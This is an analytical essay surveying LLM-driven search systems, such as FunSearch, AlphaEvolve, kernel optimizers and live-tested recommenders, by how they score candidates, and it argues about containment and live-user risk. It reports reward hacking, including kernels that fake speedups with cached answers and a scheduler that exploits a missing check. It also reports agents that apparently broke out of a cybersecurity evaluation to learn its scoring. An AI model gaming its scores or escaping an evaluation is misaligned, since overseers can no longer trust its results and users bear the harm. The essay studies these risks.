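A system qualifies if it has a language model that proposes candidates, a scorer, and a way for earlier scores to influence later proposals. This rule excludes Thompson's circuits and Ascend, which used no language model. The 25 systems include the best-known general systems, the main cases described so far, and more examples from kernel writing and recommendation, where real-world scoring is most common. They are not a random sample. Each system is dated by its first public description.

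Each system is classified by the score its search uses to choose which candidates to keep or build on. A test of the candidate finally selected goes in a separate column, even if it involves millions of users.

*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how language-model agents spent 50 rounds redesigning a recommender at Alibaba's international shopping business. The evaluator computed the score from past records by hiding one item that each user had chosen and checking whether the recommender ranked it near the top. The best change, in round 27, raised this score by 2.31%, while changes in rounds 11 and 36 each lowered it by more than 0.8%. After the search, the team ran one seven-day A/B test with 20% of users in each group. Advertising revenue rose by 1.85%, and the share of advertisements that people clicked rose by 1.02%.

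The A/B test confirmed EvoRec's result but did not guide its search. Only one model went live, so the 1.85% is not the best of many noisy live results. But a single test can't show whether the offline score ranks candidates as live users would.

Accuracy on logged behaviour counts as a simulator score. A system counts as live if A/B results regularly guide its search, even when an offline score filters the candidates first. AutoLR is a borderline case because, according to Zhang and colleagues, live results enter the memory that its agents read, but only the offline score can change the baseline.

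*Evolution of Kernels* (Chen, Lu and Zhang, 2025) optimizes code for RISC-V processors, which use an open instruction set. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) describes an Intel system, and *Kernel Foundry* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated one. *Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds simulated users to a recommender search, and *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) evolves rankings for hotel searches. Sortify, described in *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tunes product rankings for the online marketplace Shopee.

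| System | Year | Domain | Score that selects candidates | Real-world test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 2023 | Mathematics | Closed check | None needed for a cap set |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 2024 | Rules for packing and routing | Closed check on fixed problems | None reported |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 2025 | Coding agents that rewrite their own code | Closed check: tests on programming tasks | None reported |
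| ShinkaEvolve | 2025 | Mathematics and programming | Closed checks | None reported |
| SkyDiscover | 2026 | Programming, mathematics, computer systems | Closed checks and simulators | None reported |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | Mathematics and computing infrastructure | Closed checks, simulators and running time | Measurements across Google's fleet for one rule |
| OpenEvolve | 2025 | General tool | The user's choice, including simulators and running time | Depends on the user |
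| Eureka | 2023 | Robot control | Simulator | None reported |
| ArchAgent | 2026 | Processor caches | Simulator | None reported |
| MadEvolve | 2026 | Bitcoin trading | Simulator: past prices | None |
| Self-EvolveRec | 2026 | Recommendation | Simulator: past behaviour | None reported |
| EvoRank | 2026 | Hotel search | Simulator: past behaviour | None |
| EvoRec | 2026 | Advertising | Simulator: past behaviour | One seven-day A/B test |
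| AutoLR | 2026 | Recommendation | Simulator: past behaviour | A/B tests of candidates that engineers choose |
| AI CUDA Engineer | 2025 | GPU kernels | Running time | Outsiders' reruns, which exposed false speedups |
| Evolution of Kernels | 2025 | RISC-V kernels | Running time | None reported |
| Kernel-Smith | 2026 | GPU kernels | Running time | Two software projects accepted its code |
| KernelFoundry (Intel) | 2026 | GPU kernels | Running time | None reported |
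| Kernel Foundry (Hong Kong and Huawei) | 2026 | GPU kernels | Running time | None reported |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | 2026 | Protein production | Laboratory measurement | Retests by hand in larger tubes |
| YouTube's system | 2026 | Recommendation | Offline filter, then A/B tests | Part of the search |
| Sortify | 2026 | Shopping | Offline score that live results correct | Seven-day A/B test before launch |
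| AgenticRecTune | 2026 | Recommendation | A/B tests | Part of the search |
| AgentX | 2026 | Recommendation | A/B tests | Part of the search |
| A/B Agent | 2026 | Shopping | A/B tests | Part of the search |

Four systems use only closed checks, seven use simulators, six use physical measurements and five use live scores. The other three use different scorers for different tasks. All five systems that use live scores date from 2026.

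Jiang and colleagues sort the recommenders similarly. They describe AgentX and AgenticRecTune as learning from A/B tests, and YouTube's system as combining offline evaluation with live feedback.

### What the count leaves out

Eleven of the 25 systems rely on measured or live scores, but the sample over-represents domains where such scores are common, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. The five live systems come from only three companies, Google, Kuaishou and Shopee. Sixteen of the 25 systems date from 2026, so the table is a poor guide to earlier years.

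Companies are less likely to publish a search that failed with live users. Patel and Patel point out that industrial ranking systems are closed to outsiders, who therefore can't check the results. Some companies may also score candidates on live users without publishing anything.

Counting tasks instead of systems would change the proportions. *AdaEvolve* (2026), which describes one of the search methods in SkyDiscover, reports results on 185 problems, of which 172 are algorithm-design tasks, six are mathematical and seven concern computer systems. None involves live users, so this one paper would add more tasks to the count than all the live searches in the table combined.

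### Recommendation and advertising

All five live systems are for recommendation, which includes shopping, advertising and hotel search. But four of the nine systems in this group still select candidates offline.

Sortify combines the two approaches. It adjusts seven numbers that determine how strongly factors such as expected sales and advertising bids affect a ranking. Every four hours, it tries 5,000 settings on past data and puts the best one live. It then uses the live results to correct the formula that predicts live gains from gains on past data. If sales rise less than predicted, the formula predicts a smaller live gain for the same gain on past data in the next round. A language model can make larger corrections after reading the history of earlier rounds.

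In seven rounds in one country, the offline measure was 18.2% to 41.6% above the baseline, while the value of goods sold ranged from 3.6% below the baseline to 9.2% above it. The offline measure was clearly too optimistic, but each live reading covered only about 3.5 hours, so time of day and chance probably explain some of the variation. In a second country, 23 rounds produced a setting that raised sales value per user by 4.15% in a seven-day A/B test, which is better evidence than any of the four-hour rounds. Shopee launched the setting fully.

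Patel and Patel examined how much a team can achieve without live users, using Expedia hotel searches from a 2013 competition. Each candidate trained on a sample of 8,000 searches and received a score between 0 and 1 for how near the top it ranked the hotels that people booked or clicked. They then rescored the winners on 60,000 searches that the loop had not used.

In the first experiment, the language model could change only the training objective, the formula that weights the ranking model's mistakes. Scores rose steadily during the search, but on the held-out searches the best evolved objective beat the original by only 0.0002, a difference that chance easily explains. A random search did at least as well. Removing one component of an objective usually changed the score by less than 0.005, while the score's margin of error was at least 0.007, so the search was mostly selecting noise.

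In the second experiment, the language model could redesign the whole pipeline, including the input data and the combination of models. About 70% of the gains carried over to the held-out searches. The best pipeline beat a carefully tuned standard model by 0.0057, with a 95% interval of 0.0041 to 0.0073. Each run cost about $10. Hints in the prompt came partly from the competition's published winning entries, so the search did not discover everything independently.

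Patel and Patel recommend that a team measure the noise in its score and build one promising candidate by hand before spending anything on the language model. The team then starts the search only if that candidate's gain clearly exceeds the noise. A larger test set also helps. In the first experiment, increasing it from 1,600 to 6,000 searches halved the noise and tripled the gain that survived. Both steps are much cheaper than live testing, but they can't show whether today's customers would book more hotels.

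Self-EvolveRec tries to get richer feedback without real users. A language model plays users with different habits, such as broad or narrow interests, and writes criticism of the recommendations. A separate program looks for technical faults, such as nearly identical internal descriptions of different items. These reports guide the next proposal, but the score is still ordinary accuracy on past behaviour. Written criticism can explain a failure, unlike a single number, but the simulated users may complain about different things from real customers.

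### Kernels

All five kernel systems in the table score kernels by running time. So does Ran, Xie and colleagues' *KERNELBAND* (2026), which is not in the table. It uses a bandit algorithm to choose which kernel to change next and what kind of change to request.

Intel's KernelFoundry combines running time with correctness in one score:

$$f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the kernel doesn't compile}\\ 0.1 & \text{if it compiles but gives wrong results}\\ 0.5 + 0.5\,\min(1,\ s/2) & \text{if it is correct} \end{cases}$$

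Here s is the speedup over PyTorch, and 2 is the default target. A correct kernel that is as fast as PyTorch scores 0.75, and one that is 1.5 times as fast scores 0.875. Any speedup of 2× or more scores 1. The cap limits the reward for false speedups, which Wiedemann and colleagues say can reach 50×. Because of the cap, the search also can't distinguish a real speedup of 4× from one of 2× unless the operator raises the target.

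The Hong Kong and Huawei system uses a language model to compare each kernel with the original program and rejects any that the model rates as more than 50% likely to be cheating. In tests of an earlier kernel-writing model, removing such kernels cut the share of correct answers on simple operations from 55% to 19%.

Measured scoring has also spread to chips with less existing code to learn from. Chen and colleagues extracted optimization ideas from the development history of established software libraries and applied them to RISC-V. The resulting kernels beat human experts' versions on all 80 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.27×.

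### Mathematics, systems, chips and laboratories

Mathematical searches still use closed checks, and much of systems research still uses simulators. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search methods on two mathematical problems and three systems tasks from the Berkeley group, using only scores from computation or simulation.

One of these evaluators scored programs on how soon their schedules would complete 100 database transactions, but it never checked that a schedule included all 100. A program that scheduled only one transaction scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all of them scored 4,386. Running the schedule on a real database would have exposed the error, but so would a simple check for missing transactions.

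Other recent work uses fixed or recorded tests. *From Search to Signal* (2026) scores evolved problem-solving rules on a set of sample problems. *ReForge* (2026) tests rules for adjusting the quality of streamed video on 16 recordings of network conditions, and warns that an evolutionary search could fit those recordings instead of the network.

Chip designers generally have to simulate, because they can't measure a chip before it is made. Laboratory work is moving towards measured scores, but GPT-5's work with Ginkgo is the only laboratory search in the table.

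### Reasons to use real-world scores

Offline scores can stop distinguishing between candidates. When Patel and Patel trained on the full Expedia dataset, all the training objectives they compared scored within 0.001 of one another. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem at NetEase, where the expected gains shrink and the number of plausible ideas grows as a recommender matures.

Some effects also appear only when a system is in use. In AgenticRecTune, the combined predictions go through sorting, cut-offs and business rules before users see a result, so Wu and colleagues use A/B tests to judge the whole process. A live system may differ from what its operators think they are running. In *RecSys Factory* (2026), an agent found that a separate system had reduced one item's weight to 1/67 of the value the operator had set, so an offline test using the intended weight would not have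 matched the live system.

*AgentX* claims that A/B results are the signal least susceptible to noise. This is hard to defend, since the paper elsewhere describes live data as noisy, delayed and sometimes incomplete.

Large apps also already have systems for running experiments on their users. AgentX runs its tests through Kuaishou's existing system for dividing users among experiments. Testing is even easier for kernel developers, since any team with the right chip can time its code in milliseconds. A power company has no comparable way to try hundreds of new control rules on its grid.

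### Reasons to stay with computation

Running a seven-day A/B test for each of EvoRec's 50 rounds, one after another, would have taken 350 days. Testing four candidates at a time against a shared control group, with 20% of users in each group, would cut this to 13 weeks, but every user would be in an experiment throughout. By contrast, the comparison by Oved and colleagues allowed up to 120,000 proposals, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each of three methods on each of five tasks.

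Generating proposals has also become cheap. Running AutoLR's language models costs 3 to 4 yuan (about half a US dollar) per round, excluding the cost of training the recommender. As a result, more proposals have to be tested on the same live users.

Many companies also require a person to approve candidates before live use, because the company has to answer for a bad candidate's effects on customers. In *RecSys Factory*, the agent replayed 8.44 million requests from one day and predicted revenue gains of 18% to 47% for four items. An operator adopted three of the suggested changes. Over the next 14 days, revenue moved in the predicted direction, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the predicted amounts were right.

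In mathematics, real-world measurements would usually be worse scorers than the formal checks researchers already have. Machine-checked proofs made formal checks even more useful in autumn 2026. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, had passed computer proof checkers. Andreas Maier wrote the same month that OpenAI's proof of how many operations the Fourier transform needs also has a machine-checked version. Proof checkers give mathematicians a certainty that real-world measurements can't, although checking a finished proof is different from scoring every attempt in a search.

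### A shift in scoring or a spread to new fields

Automated discovery has mainly spread to fields that already relied on real-world tests. Programmers timed kernels, and recommendation companies ran A/B tests, long before language models began proposing candidates. "Drift" is therefore a misleading word for most of this history, because it suggests that existing searches gradually replaced closed checks with tests on live users.

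A few projects changed their scorers. AlphaEvolve added simulators and chip timings to FunSearch's closed checks, and YouTube's team tuned one set of reward settings using only live results. AgentX still relies mainly on offline accuracy for its research on new models.

AutoLR could become a clearer example of drift. Zhang and colleagues eventually want to automate its A/B tests and full launches also. If the system then used live results to choose the next baseline code, it would have moved from simulator scores to live ones.

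## What changes when the score depends on the world

AutoLR scores its candidates on past records, so most of its bad ideas use some of NetEase's training time but never reach the app's users. If it used live results to select its baseline code, users would encounter many more of those ideas. The table compares AutoLR with eight other searches.

| Search | Same score twice? | Cost and delay per score | Side effects of scoring | Who can stop a candidate | What went wrong |
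|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, cap sets | Yes | Under a tenth of a cent; up to 30 seconds | None | The evaluator rejects invalid programs | Most runs missed the best result |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes for exact checks, roughly for chip timings | Up to about 100 compute-hours | None beyond the use of computers and chips | Engineers, before the result goes into use | In a cache search, a candidate dropped memory traffic |
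| AI CUDA Engineer | Roughly | Cost not published; milliseconds per run | None | Nobody did before publication | A "150×" speedup was really a slowdown |
| Berkeley's spot schedulers | Yes | About 5 cents; 45 seconds | None | Researchers watching the search | Most repeat searches lost to the human rule |
| Thompson's tone circuit | Only at similar temperatures on the same part of the chip | 5 seconds | None noticeable | The researcher | The circuit did not transfer to other chips |
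| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | Typically within 17% between wells | About 13 cents of ingredients; 20 hours | Used-up materials | Checking software and laboratory staff | Small wells poorly predicted results in tubes |
| YouTube | No | Hours offline, then days or weeks live | Viewers get the candidate | The online agent, then engineers | Some gains on the page didn't show up across YouTube |
| A/B Agent | No | One or two days on 10% of traffic | Shoppers get the candidate | Experts, but only for risks to the system | Guardrail readings fell in early rounds |
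| AutoLR | Roughly | Half a dollar for language models, plus training; often days per cycle | None before the A/B test | Engineers, then a launch review | Lucky scores could change the baseline |

Delay and side effects vary more between searches than the cost of a single score does. Scoring a recipe at Ginkgo costs only a few cents more than scoring a simulated spot scheduler, but the result takes most of a day instead of under a minute. Every search had failures, including those with exact scores. A failed cap set program wasted a little computing, while a bad ranking gave real people worse recommendations.

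Repeatability can also vary a lot within one search. Smith and colleagues tested each finalist in eight small wells, and the standard deviation was about 3% of the average yield for one recipe and about 74% for another. The cause of such a difference is harder to find when the laboratory is operated remotely. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the field, notes that customers of these laboratories have difficulty inspecting how their samples were handled. They may not be able to tell whether a poor result came from the recipe or from a badly filled well.

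### Filters, retests and approval

Most searches whose scores are slow to measure use a faster filter first. At Kuaishou, language-model judges grade strategies before shoppers see them. Jiang and colleagues found that grades for correctness had a correlation of 0.74 with live results, which makes them a useful filter. But this correlation can cover only strategies that went live, so it doesn't show how many good ones a low grade would have excluded.

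In Shopee's Sortify, Cheng and colleagues continuously check the filter by tracking the "transfer rate", which is the live gain divided by the offline gain. If a setting improves the offline measure by 30% and live sales by 6%, the transfer rate is 0.2. A falling rate is a sign that the search may be improving only the offline measure, although a single short live test is too noisy to establish this.

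AgenticRecTune is an exception, because Wu and colleagues let it skip offline scores altogether. YouTube's team also tuned four reward settings using only live results. Wang and colleagues call direct optimization of live metrics intractable in general, because the feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy. Yet tuning those settings took two weeks, after engineers had tried for several months and failed to improve both the page's own metric and YouTube's overall one. Live search is probably more practical with four settings than with hundreds of possible code changes.

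Many of the searches also retest their winners, but a retest is no longer a held-out check once its results go back into the search. Ginkgo's team retested leading recipes in larger wells and gave the results to GPT-5. This was a sensible way to find better recipes, but it meant that later results from the larger wells were not independent of the search. Sortify's team kept its search separate from the final seven-day test by freezing its settings before the test began.

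Human approval comes at different points. NetEase's engineers choose candidates before any live test, while YouTube's mainly review the results afterwards.

The guardrails also differ. Zhang and colleagues compare AutoLR's strict limits to a veto in a human launch review, but A/B Agent's formula for live results has no such veto.

### The containment argument

A closed check limits what a search can affect while it is still learning. The argument for treating this as a form of containment goes as follows:

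1. With a closed check, each candidate can run in a sealed environment.
2. Its score depends only on the candidate and fixed data, so the search has no need to influence anything outside.
3. The search can fail millions of times without affecting anyone. Only the finished result leaves, and people can examine it first.
4. With a live score, the search has to put candidates into use to learn how good they are.
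5. Selection favours whatever raises the reading, including methods that the operator never considered.
6. A harmful method can therefore affect people during the search, before anyone has examined a finished result.

If a program in FunSearch's cap set search tampers with the scoring code, the damage stays inside the sandbox, and the researchers can fix the code and start again.

The AI CUDA Engineer's scores did not depend only on the candidate and fixed data. Its kernels could score well because an earlier run had left the right answer in memory. Thompson's circuit depended on temperature, and some of Layzell's oscillators depended on a nearby soldering iron. In each case, the surroundings affected the score, but the candidate had little effect on its surroundings. This kind of dependence makes a result less reliable but doesn't put many people at risk.

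Some physical tests also affect things outside the computer. The fusion controller strained a real reactor while holding its plasma steady. At Ginkgo, the effects were mostly limited to the contents of the wells, because GPT-5 could choose only from ingredients that staff had stocked. It also suggested enzymes, but the laboratory never tested most of them because they were not commercially available. Restricting what each candidate can do can therefore keep physical tests largely contained.

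The live searches at YouTube, Kuaishou and Shopee have to expose people to a candidate to find out whether it works. Sortify's first 11 rounds in its second country had a 30% win rate for sales value, so most of the settings that real shoppers received did not improve sales. Short readings are noisy, though, and some of those settings may have been harmless.

AutoLR is still mostly contained, since the KEEP ratchet can't put a model in front of users by itself. But users respond to the models that engineers launch, and their behaviour enters the logs AutoLR uses to score later candidates.

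Closed scoring alone doesn't keep capable agents contained. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how it was scored.

### Replies to the argument

Companies ran A/B tests long before language models began proposing what to test. A new ranking formula can harm users whether an engineer or a program wrote it, and large companies already have systems for limiting a test's traffic and stopping it early. These points are a good reply to the concern that any single test might harm users.

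A longer series of tests gives an automated search more chances to exploit a flaw in the metric, as the ICLR 2026 study of kernels suggests. Engineers can exploit a metric too, but they try fewer ideas and may reject one that they would be embarrassed to explain to colleagues.

Small changes can add up, so it is also not enough to reply that each one is small and reversible. Most of YouTube's launches moved its overall metric by less than 0.1%, and engineers can restore an old model quickly. But suppose a guardrail allows each launch to worsen a metric by up to 1% relative to the current version. Twenty launches that each lower it by 0.5% would all pass, yet together they would lower it by about 9.5%. Comparing the current version with one from a year earlier would reveal the decline.

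Some changes aren't small. On a second YouTube surface, the agent's new model architecture raised that surface's own metric by 1.10% (interval 0.98% to 1.22%). Restoring the old model would reverse the code change, but it wouldn't return the money shoppers had spent or the time viewers had lost. A recommender may also have changed people's interests.

Human approval offers stronger protection, especially at NetEase, where it comes before the A/B test. Approval after the test can protect other users, but not the people in the test. The workload is also a problem, because if a careful review took half an hour, reviewing the roughly 100 experiments that YouTube's agent runs each week would take 50 hours. Reviewers who look only at the metrics the search has optimized may also miss harms that those metrics don't measure. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to spend more time setting guardrails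 and ethical constraints, but this would help only if somebody can measure what those constraints are meant to protect.

Finally, the loop has no goal of its own, but the containment argument doesn't require one. Thompson's search program ranked circuits by score and had no plan to exploit the physics of the chip, so it is fair to object to describing such a search as scheming. But Layzell's search produced radio receivers because they scored well, and a search over recommendations could favour a manipulative one for the same reason.

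The reply is also less convincing when a language model proposes the candidates. In its prompt, YouTube lists the live metrics in order of importance and asks the agent to maximize them. The agent can read past results, form a theory of what raises those metrics and write code to test it. It could therefore look for an exploit deliberately, whereas random mutation could find one only by chance. Wang and colleagues don't report that their agent looked for one.

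### The case for real-world scores

The containment argument concerns the drawbacks of live scoring. One argument for it is that AI systems need feedback from the world to discover anything new. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts two sources of reward. In human prejudgement, an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. A grounded reward comes from the consequences themselves, such as exam results for a language tutor or a person's report of how a cake tasted.

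Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually puts a ceiling on performance, because a system can't learn to prefer a strategy that its raters undervalue. Ginkgo's results partly support this, since some of its best recipes had received low grades in advance. Thompson's circuit is a clearer example, because an engineer who judged the design on paper would probably have rejected it after seeing that several important cells had no connection to the output.

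This argument still allows some closed checks. Silver and Sutton's examples include AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system. They also count measurements from a materials simulator as grounded. For them, a grounded reward comes from an action's effects, and in mathematics a computer can often calculate those effects without contact with people.

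Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve, such as a sudoku. His "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. A summary by NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (roughly, "Whatever is easy to verify, AI will do"), lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

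- there is an objectively right or wrong answer;
- a check takes seconds;
- many candidates can go through the check at once;
- the result has little noise and closely tracks true quality;
- the score is graded, so that candidates can be ranked.

The cap set search meets all five of Wei's conditions. An A/B test gives a graded score, but it takes days, is noisy, and can handle only as many candidates as the traffic allows. Wei's argument therefore implies that progress will be slower with live scoring.

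Wei's argument is about where AI will improve most easily, while Silver and Sutton's is about how far it can go. They conflict when the quick check is a poor guide to quality. An offline recommendation score may be fast and exactly repeatable, but if it doesn't predict what viewers value, it also fails Wei's fourth condition. A slow live test could then be the better scorer if it tracks what viewers value more closely and the operator can include enough users to overcome the noise.

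NOTA6 also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing answers or tests beforehand. As a first step, this often takes fewer resources than live scoring. The database-scheduling task, for example, only needed a check for missing transactions, but no similar check exists for whether someone will still be glad next month that they watched a video.

### Where reward hacking goes

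More realistic scores remove some forms of reward hacking. A kernel that returns stored answers fails inside a working language model, and a job scheduler that exploits a transfer fee missing from the test gains nothing once a cloud provider charges that fee. These exploits depend on a difference between the test and actual use, so they stop working when the score comes from actual use.

Other exploits appear where an accurately measured quantity is only a proxy for what the operator wants. Layzell's radio receivers produced real voltages, and a recommender scored on watch time can raise real watch time without making viewers more satisfied.

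Kuaishou's trial may show a mild form of this. The gain in sales value kept rising between A/B Agent's third and fifth rounds, while the gain in orders fell from 2.674% to 1.053%. The gain in clicks peaked at 1.235% in the second round and was 0.370% in the last. The intervals are wide, so chance could explain these differences, and a shop may reasonably prefer fewer, larger orders. But if the company had wanted to help more shoppers find something to buy, the third strategy would look better than the fifth.

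Silver and Sutton propose a way to correct such problems. For example, a user might ask a health assistant to improve their fitness, and a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use these reports to adjust the network. YouTube's search also has an adjustable reward inside a loop that uses live metrics, but the company chooses those metrics, whereas the user's own reports would guide the health assistant.

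User feedback can correct a reward that overcounts steps and leaves out a sore knee. Feedback is less reliable when the assistant can influence it, for example by praising the user or setting easy goals. The user might then report high satisfaction while their fitness stayed the same. Measuring fitness independently would expose this, but if the assistant optimized that measurement too, the operator would need another check.

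With live scores, much of the reward hacking therefore happens in the real world, where the damage can be harder to repair. Sakana AI could correct its evaluation code and rerun its kernels. A shop that discovers a flawed sales metric can change the metric and withdraw the strategy, but it can't rerun the test on the same shoppers as they were before, and some of them may have bought things they regret.
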